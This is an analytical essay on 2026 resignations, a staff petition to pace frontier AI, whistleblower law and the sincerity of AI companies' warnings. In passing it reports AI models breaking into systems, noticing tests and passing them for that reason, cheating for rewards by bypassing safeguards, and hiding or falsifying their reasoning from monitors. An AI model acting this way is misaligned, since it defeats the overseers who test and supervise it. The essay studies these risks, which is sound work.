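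The figure is not unusual among researchers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Those questions covered more outcomes than the death of every human, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than the typical respondent, even though the numbers match.

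A credence of this size is a strong reason to want the danger reduced, but whether Hubinger should resign depends on how much he changes the risk by staying. Staying could therefore be right or wrong whether he thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

### The complaint that he revealed nothing

Forlini (2026) complained in the Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Coxon named no project to shut down and nobody who should step down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

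Krietzberg is right about the practices, and Coxon's interview with Axios supports him. Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he had no such misconduct there to expose. His case rests on companies' incentives and on events that were already public, including the summer's break-ins by AI models, which he cited to Axios as evidence of the danger. He did disclose that executives were more afraid in private than they sounded in public, which outsiders could not easily have known.

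Forlini's complaint that Coxon proposed nothing goes a little too far, since he proposed a temporary ban on improving models. But he did not say who would impose it, how long it would last or what would end it. He gave the general public nothing to do and addressed his main appeal to researchers, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a call to rethink their work. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Employees can call for different conditions without resigning, so Coxon was asking for less than Bengio did in his letter a month later.

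Insiders have been wrong before, which is another reason for caution. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. Coxon is also limited in what he can say about Anthropic's safety work, because he was there only a short time and safety was not his job. He is a better witness to how fast models are improving and to what his colleagues said around him.

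### Sharma and Hitzig in February

Mrinank Sharma, who had worked at Anthropic since August 2023, led its safeguards research team. In February 2026 he published a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". CNN reported that he did not explain why he was leaving. He came closest when he remarked that, during his time at the company, he had often seen how difficult it was to "let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

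According to The American Bazaar, Sharma wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity". Williams also used the word "integrity" for what George would lose in the weapons laboratory. Unlike George, who can name the work he objects to, Sharma named neither a decision he thought wrong nor a person who had prevented a better one, so readers cannot tell whether he was morally distressed in the narrow sense.

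Sharma said he hoped to take a poetry degree and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". Gizmodo wondered sarcastically whether this meant he would tell the public what he had seen at Anthropic. He also planned to move back to Britain and become "invisible for a period of time", which led PC Gamer to joke that his shares might just have vested. There is no evidence for that, though he probably owned some after two and a half years at Anthropic.

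Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet, gave a much more specific reason for leaving OpenAI, which was the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on Monday 9 February, the day it began testing the advertisements, and explained her decision in the New York Times that Wednesday, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026).

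Hitzig objected to combining advertising with what people tell ChatGPT, though, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported, she accepted that models are expensive to run and did not think advertising wrong in itself. Users had confided their illnesses, relationship problems and beliefs about God, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior motive. A company that sells advertising based on these confidences could manipulate people in ways that, she wrote, "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

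In January, OpenAI had said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the model's answers and not show them near sensitive topics (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). Hitzig did not trust the company to keep such promises, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She had some reason for doubt, since Altman had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and OpenAI adopted it less than two years later.

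Her fear is easier to check than a fear of extinction. If OpenAI loosens one of its limits, users will be able to see the change. But outsiders would probably need access to OpenAI's data to detect hidden manipulation.

### Robinson and the nuclear comparison

David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that the company's culture was broken. He repeated the criticism on American public radio a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

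Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from what goes wrong, which Altman defends. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the way the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

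He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup so that no single human mistake leads to disaster. The benefit of layers is easy to calculate. If each of two safeguards fails once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, both fail together once in ten thousand:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

But if one weakness disables both safeguards, the second adds nothing and the chance of failure remains one in a hundred. AI safeguards may well share weaknesses. A model that can tell when it is being tested, as Coxon described, might pass every test for the same reason. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. He is probably right about careful planning, but nuclear engineers have never had to plan for this problem, because a reactor can't recognise an inspection.

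OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson said it was also making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Most of these measures correct faults that had already caused incidents, so they fit Robinson's description of trial and error. A better answer is that OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra that same week, after the model failed the company's safety tests and before any customer had used it.

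### What each of them gained and gave up

All four gained the freedom to speak but used it very differently. Hitzig and Robinson wrote arguments that their former employer could answer point by point. Coxon reached by far the most people with a shorter and less detailed case. Sharma used his freedom least, because he neither said what had gone wrong at Anthropic nor stayed in public view.

Coxon probably gave up the least influence over safety. He had been a pretraining researcher at Anthropic for four months and had little say in its precautions. By leaving, he also ended a small contribution to the race, of the kind Glover would count. Hitzig had worked on how OpenAI priced its models, but the company had already made the decision she opposed.

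Sharma and Robinson gave up more. Sharma's successor will decide what the safeguards team studies, and may be less troubled than he was. Robinson had led the writing of the reports in which OpenAI tells the public how it tested its products. If he could have made those reports franker, the public lost something that an essay in The Atlantic cannot replace, but if the company would not have let him, he lost little by leaving.

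Coxon's resignation was the most effective because others stayed and spoke out. His claim that senior people were privately afraid was hearsay until Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. They could speak for the people still building the models, as Coxon no longer could.

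## Employees who stay and object together

Six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, Coxon joined more than a thousand other employees of AI companies in signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a request to the US government. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In Hirschman's terms, the signatories were using voice, and acting together made it hard to treat them as a few unhappy individuals.

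### The request and its wording

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", by which they meant recursive self-improvement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories reason that AI companies may be close to automating their research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need extra time. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

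The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Stan (2026) wrote that this was "not a call to stop" (*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the public list of signatories from the first day, including comments from 70 of them. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because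 he would rather somebody planned it in advance than improvised it in a crisis.

Mowshowitz thinks the statement was deliberately vague so that all these people could sign it, and he admires it for that. Soares, whose criticism he quotes at length, considers it too soft. The statement opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed. Soares replies that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the commute it might offer. He also objects to "emerging risks", which a reader may take to mean today's hacking incidents and a signatory may take to mean human extinction. The vague wording attracted signatures, but as a result they show agreement only that a brake should exist.

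### Who signed

The count was 1,134 on the first day. Notebookcheck found 1,293 names two days later, and the programmer and blogger Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. On the first-day list, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, with a few at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. He also quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared a slightly later count with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

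| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, including a security officer at Google Cloud, so the last figure may be too high for DeepMind. People who did not sign do not necessarily oppose the petition. *We Should Slow Down*, for example, is a blog post by someone who strongly supports it but was on holiday while it circulated.

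Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Amodei signed, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's signatories included Pachocki, by then its chief scientist, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety. Leike, Hubinger and Carlsmith also signed.

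The statement is a strange protest, since so many of its signatories are managers and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), which also describes his remarks, attributes the help to OpenAI's researchers, so it is unclear how far the company's leadership was involved. Either way, OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their company's public position, and Anthropic employees with their chief executive.

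Signing therefore carried little risk at those two companies, though it may have been riskier elsewhere. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. One Google employee, Swante Scholz, wrote under his own name that he worried "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The list does not include their reasons, but they may have feared their employers, online abuse or attention.

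A few of the comments come close to moral distress in the narrow sense. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid of all paths I see" that do not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder. Both think the companies should slow down together. Neither can make them do it, but they can still decide what work to do in the meantime, as Coxon did.

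The list may also reduce the distrust that keeps companies racing, even though signing required little of the signers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows a thing and knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, made the same point about staff in China and the United States. A public list lets researchers at one company see that their counterparts at another also want a way to slow down, though it doesn't commit either company to using it.

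### Why they asked the state

The signatories gave competition as their reason in the statement. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said in his comment, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Nolan adds that each company would need proof that the others had slowed down. Rivals can't easily inspect one another, but a government could send inspectors to all of them and apply the same rules at the same time.

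Antitrust law is another obstacle. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, named it in her comment on the list, and Penington mentioned it too. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint decision by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back new models could look like one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. However, competitors are generally free to lobby the government together, so a petition is one of the legally safest things they can do jointly.

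Antitrust law explains less than it may seem to, because it concerns agreements and has never prevented a company from pausing alone, as OpenAI did in August. It also leaves room for some cooperation. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. In September Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work on common safety requirements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

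### The government's answer

In the two months before the statement, Nolan writes, the administration's export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government had few published rules for these decisions. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and Axios reported that he wanted the government to have the tools and decide whether to use them.

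On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the risks concerned him, but that it felt "a little bit weird" for AI companies to beg for regulation, which reminded him of a Trojan horse. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the president's refusal mainly to his view of AI as a contest with China, and calls Congress divided and inactive. By late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as almost alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules.

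Vance's suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can use regulation to burden smaller competitors and OpenAI helped with the wording. But the signatories asked for a way to slow the most advanced research, which their own employers conduct. A company that only wanted to keep out newcomers would have had little reason to ask for that.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists among its steps stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor for each company, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories acknowledged that laws might follow "over time". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing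 ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These steps could help an outsider learn whether one company is careful, but they give no one a means of slowing the whole field and involve no other country, so the administration did not grant what the employees had asked for.

The staff had asked the government to act because their employers could not coordinate. On 3 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI instead called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves at once, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

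### Doubts about models the public has not seen

By the autumn, the argument inside the companies had moved from how they might one day slow down to what to do with models they had already trained. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published in Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

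The sources described two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing its safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or falsify that reasoning to satisfy whoever is checking. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others are not convinced.

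The staff were debating several responses:

- The companies could stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally.
- They could keep the models themselves private but sell products built on them, for example in science and mathematics.
- They could stop training new models altogether.

Keeping a model private reduces misuse by customers, but it does little about a model that misbehaves on its own, as an unreleased one did in the Hugging Face break-in. A company that released nothing could still use its models to automate its research and carry out the recursive self-improvement that the July signatories feared, and outsiders would know less about it. Anthropic's spokesperson made part of this argument to Mills, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models would also create a political problem, because the companies would keep the most powerful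 technology for themselves, an arrangement much like the one Altman had rejected in October.

Only ending training would deal with all of this, and that would cost the companies the most. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and some felt the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in pretraining. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that many employees have these doubts.

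It is hard to know how many people "many" refers to. Even if all of the about 24 sources worked at the two companies, they would be 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people Trask counted there, and some of the people Mills quotes on the debate were outsiders. She did not say how many sources came from each company or how many had worked with the models in question. People who talk to a reporter against their employer's wishes are probably more worried than their colleagues. Some may also want to influence an internal argument, and outsiders cannot test their claims about a model that only the company can use. The headline's claim that the models are too powerful "to ever release" is stronger than the reporting, since some of the sources expect a solution.

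On-the-record statements make the account more believable. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Hubinger publicly agreed that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Six days after Mills's article, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases. The anonymous sources also claim that the worry is widespread among staff, which an outsider can't check. A company could settle this by letting an independent body survey its employees anonymously.

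### Whether to hand decisions to AI

The day after that report, Axios published another, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. It reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

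Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works well for self-driving cars, which make life-critical decisions every minute but go where people choose and can be banned by a city. It works less well for tasks that shape later choices. Claude already leads many of Anthropic's AI development tasks, and whoever does that work influences what the next model values and how well people can supervise it. A company could have a sensible reason for delegating each task and still end up handing over the direction of the research. Democratic control would then depend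 on someone noticing in time, which is one reason the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted more time.

Nobody knows how many Anthropic employees hold the view that Axios described, and Altman and Wang had something to gain from the contrast because they run or help to run rival companies. Still, the dispute suggests that employees who are afraid may fear different things. Those who believe that people must always keep control will see a model escaping it as the catastrophe, while those who expect to hand over control eventually will worry that it happens too early or to a system with bad values. People from both groups could sign the same petition and then disagree about what would make it safe to speed up again.

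### Raising concerns inside a technology company

Researchers studied technology workers with ethical objections before most of the public had heard of frontier AI. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most were current or former members of AI ethics teams, and four worked on machine learning but not on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

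The ethics workers said their colleagues were friendly and usually willing to help, but they lacked authority and resources because their leaders had not committed to the work. The companies were organised around product launches, so a concern that might delay one was likely to go unaddressed. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and a harm that did not happen is difficult to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that the workers relied on to persuade people. Many of them were therefore in a similar position to Jameton's nurse, and had to raise problems as individuals and at their own risk, which was greatest for those from marginalised backgrounds.

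Malone-Gawu (2025) reached similar conclusions after interviewing nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI. The practitioners described good intentions that weakened as deadlines approached and policies remained unclear. Many saw regulation as a protection for careful work and wanted common standards like those in the European Union's AI Act. In the July petition, staff similarly asked a government for something their employers could not or would not provide.

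Neither sample closely resembles the staff of a frontier company. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, of whom at most one in six took part. Many of the others refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the people with the most to reveal may be missing. The companies in the study had at least about 6,000 employees, which would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. The interviewees mostly worked on issues such as fairness and privacy, often from outside the teams that built the product. Frontier researchers tend to be harder to replace, may own valuable shares, and can read about their own fears in their chief executive's essays.

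That last difference probably matters most, because an ethics worker in 2022 had to persuade leaders that a problem existed, whereas a safety researcher at Anthropic works for leaders who say it exists and cite the race as their reason for carrying on. The findings about launches and reorganisations seem more likely to apply to frontier staff. Robinson made the same complaint about launches at OpenAI, which had also dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of forming it. To find out whether the other findings apply, somebody would have to interview frontier staff, and their employers would have to promise not to punish them for taking part.

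### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken a rule. This is a poor fit for AI, because a company can train a model that its own staff consider a threat to humanity without breaking any law. The principal measures differ in how they treat such a danger:

| Measure | Status | Does it cover a lawful danger? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
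| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | Protection for reports under the Act since August 2026 | Generally no, because the report must concern a breach |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in the US Congress in May 2025 | Yes, if Congress passed it |

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks from a developer's work, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A covered employee who reasonably believes that the work poses such a danger can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. The largest developers must also provide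 an anonymous internal channel. A researcher in pretraining may be the first to see how capable a new model is, but probably does not qualify for the protection.

The European rules protect a wider range of workers, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. A danger is also more likely to count as a breach there, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But an employee who thinks the company is following every rule and still putting people's lives at risk has no breach to report. Protection against dismissal also depends on the employment law of EU countries, so it is little help to employees in San Francisco.

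Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed federal Act would fill much of the gap. It would protect employees and contractors at AI companies who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the company had broken a law. They could report it to regulators, Congress or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

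All three measures are designed mainly for reports to an official or a manager, while the people who have had the most influence spoke to the public. SB 53 would probably not have covered Coxon's posts on X, because of both his job and his audience. Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, may have had the right job, but the law does not protect disclosures to The Atlantic. Hitzig objected to advertising, which is far below the catastrophic threshold. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked in 2024 to be protected if they went public after other channels failed, and American law still does not offer that protection for a danger of this kind that breaks no law. The requirement that a danger be specific is also a problem for anyone who shares the July signatories' worry, which was about a race between all the companies and not a fault in one company's model.

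## Whether the warnings are sincere and what they have changed

People can be legally protected from being fired for warning about AI and still not be believed. Many critics think the AI companies' own warnings are marketing. Even if the warnings are sincere, they may have had little effect on which models the companies train and release.

### The charge that fear is good for business

A company that warns that its technology might end the world is also boasting to customers and investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may then frighten governments into writing rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

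Anthropic's timing has encouraged this suspicion. It proposed a coordinated slowdown on 4 June 2026, a few days after confidentially filing to go public and not long after a funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

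Critics also compare what the companies tell the public with what they tell legislators. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in a post that Axios quoted that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to argue the opposite of their public message. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

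This lobbying counts against the theory that the companies want rules to keep out competitors. A company with that aim should welcome an expensive audit that it can afford and a start-up can't. Opposing audits suggests that the company would rather have no rules, and that its leaders' fears don't decide what its lobbyists ask for.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill is the best evidence of self-interest. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft would have let outside evaluators certify themselves without meeting any standards or holding a licence. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but did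 not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it. Self-protection is a more plausible motive than keeping out newcomers, and it is compatible with a real fear of AI. But it is still self-interest, and it shaped the remedy Anthropic offered to Congress.

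### Evidence that the fear is real

The warnings are older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post of February 2015. OpenAI was founded nearly a year later, so he cannot have been promoting its products, though he may already have been thinking about starting a company. In June 2015 he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did.

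Altman also became less alarming as he had more to sell. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old and very successful, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". If he had been using fear as advertising and found that it worked, he probably wouldn't have dropped it then. He may have changed his mind, or learned that investors and regulators prefer optimism.

Other companies with large AI businesses have mostly avoided talk of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear sold AI, these companies would have had strong reason to spread it. Their avoidance of the subject is good evidence against an industry-wide marketing plot, but weaker evidence about any single company,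 since a small laboratory needs to stand out more than Meta does.

Private statements also help test sincerity, because someone who exaggerates for effect should sound calmer in private. Coxon instead described executives who sound more worried in private than in the press. An employee at one of the companies, who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", told a journalist around the end of 2023 that the concern was usually genuine. Both were reporting what other people had said. Altman's 2015 email to Musk is better evidence because he did not write it for publication. In it, he took the danger for granted while proposing to build the technology.

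People with no stake in an AI company have raised the alarm too. Two researchers used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 experts why they had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. All of them thought the rapid development and deployment of advanced AI was inappropriate and potentially very dangerous. Many did not expect or even want a pause, and they worried less about extinction than about convincing falsehoods, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Most did not blame the developers, and some hoped the letter would give a cautious company an excuse to slow down.

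The researchers spoke only to people who had signed the letter, some of whom worked in industry, so the study can't show how common these worries are among experts. It does show that people outside the leading companies had their own reasons for thinking the race unsafe. It gives much less support to the specific fear of extinction, and it is a reason not to assume that everyone who signs a letter believes all of it.

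### How a belief can be sincere and convenient

A belief can be both honest and profitable, though most people who argue over whether the warnings are marketing assume that speakers either believe what they say or say it for gain. Bengio's account of his own career shows that someone can sincerely hold a reassuring belief because it lets him keep doing work he loves. An alarming belief can also let someone keep working if it comes with a reason to continue.

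Leaders such as Amodei believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that a careful company should therefore build it. Critics often treat these as one belief. The first is inconvenient for the leaders because it suggests stopping, but the second turns the danger into a reason to raise money, recruit and stay ahead. Their self-interest is therefore mainly a reason to doubt the second belief, and the evidence that they fear AI supports only the first.

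The belief that AI is dangerous but not too dangerous to build can spread without anyone being deceived. Researchers who think AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't start AI companies, and those who see no danger have little reason to prefer a safety-minded employer. A company like Anthropic will therefore attract people who hold this belief, and investors will finance the founders whose convictions lead to a product.

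Newport guesses that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees follow a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, and that they are acting against their market interest. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and permission to run for days unsupervised, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. He probably underestimates the commercial value of agents that can work alone for long periods. But if he is right about the ideology, the leaders are sincere, but people who expect their work to save the world may accept risks that a profit-seeking company would refuse.

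### What the warnings cost

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a costly signal can help to separate conviction from talk. Suppose an observer thinks a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Nine in ten sincere people would warn the public, and so would six in ten insincere ones, who enjoy the attention. After hearing a warning, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at:

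0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%

Now suppose that three in ten sincere people would give up a fortune and resign, but only two in a hundred insincere people would. If the observer, again starting from even odds, learns only that the researcher resigned, the chance is:

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 94%

If the researcher stays, it is:

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98) ≈ 42%

Resigning is strong evidence that a person's warnings are sincere. Most sincere people stay, however, so staying is only weak evidence of insincerity. That Hubinger still works at Anthropic is therefore a poor reason to dismiss his fear.

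The main cases differ a good deal in what they cost and who paid:

| Case | Fear or complaint | Constraint named | Action | Cost | Who could reverse it | Did it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | Misuse, and AI taking control | Reluctance to criticise his employer | Left Google | A part-time job late in his career | Hinton, if Google agreed | No |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | A chief executive they could not trust | Poor information from management | Dismissed Altman | Most lost their seats | Staff and investors, who forced a reversal in days | No |
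| Leike, 2024 | Safety losing out to products | Superiors and scarce computing power | Resigned | His team, though he soon had similar work at Anthropic | Leike, if OpenAI agreed | No |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Irresponsible conduct near AGI | A non-disparagement agreement | Refused to sign | Put most of his family's wealth at risk | Kokotajlo, by signing | No |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Threats from the government | Refused the military's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and a risk to other business | Anthropic's leaders | No, and OpenAI made its own deal that night |
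| Altman, August 2026 | Loss of control | Lack of common standards | Paused some training | Delay, with no published total | OpenAI's leaders | No |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Extinction | The race between companies | Resigned and left the industry | Unvested Anthropic shares | Coxon, if a company hired him | No |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Failures that grow with each model | A culture of constant launches | Resigned and published his reasons | His job and his role in safety reports | Robinson, if OpenAI agreed | No |
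| Amodei, November 2026 | Progress outrunning control | Rivals and authoritarian states | Delayed pretraining | Part of Anthropic's lead, though its shares rose | Anthropic's leaders | No, though OpenAI announced a similar step |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Progress that is too fast | Everyone would have to agree | Endorsed a slower pace | None visible | Hassabis | No |
| Musk, 2023–2026 | AI beyond human control | AI is coming anyway | Signed the pause letter and founded xAI | None visible | Musk | No |
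| Staff petition, July 2026 | Automated research outrunning control | Competition | Asked the US government for a way to slow down | Little at OpenAI and Anthropic | Each signatory | No |

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His departure resembles Rotblat's more than Leike's because he stopped working for companies that build frontier models, but he has not published what he gave up by leaving.

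Employees in these cases mostly gave up their own money or careers, while executives mostly used their companies' money and time. An executive with a large stake shares the company's loss but can also reverse the decision. Altman has said OpenAI will postpone its sale of shares until it can "make confident safety decisions". Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the postponement probably did not leave it short of money.

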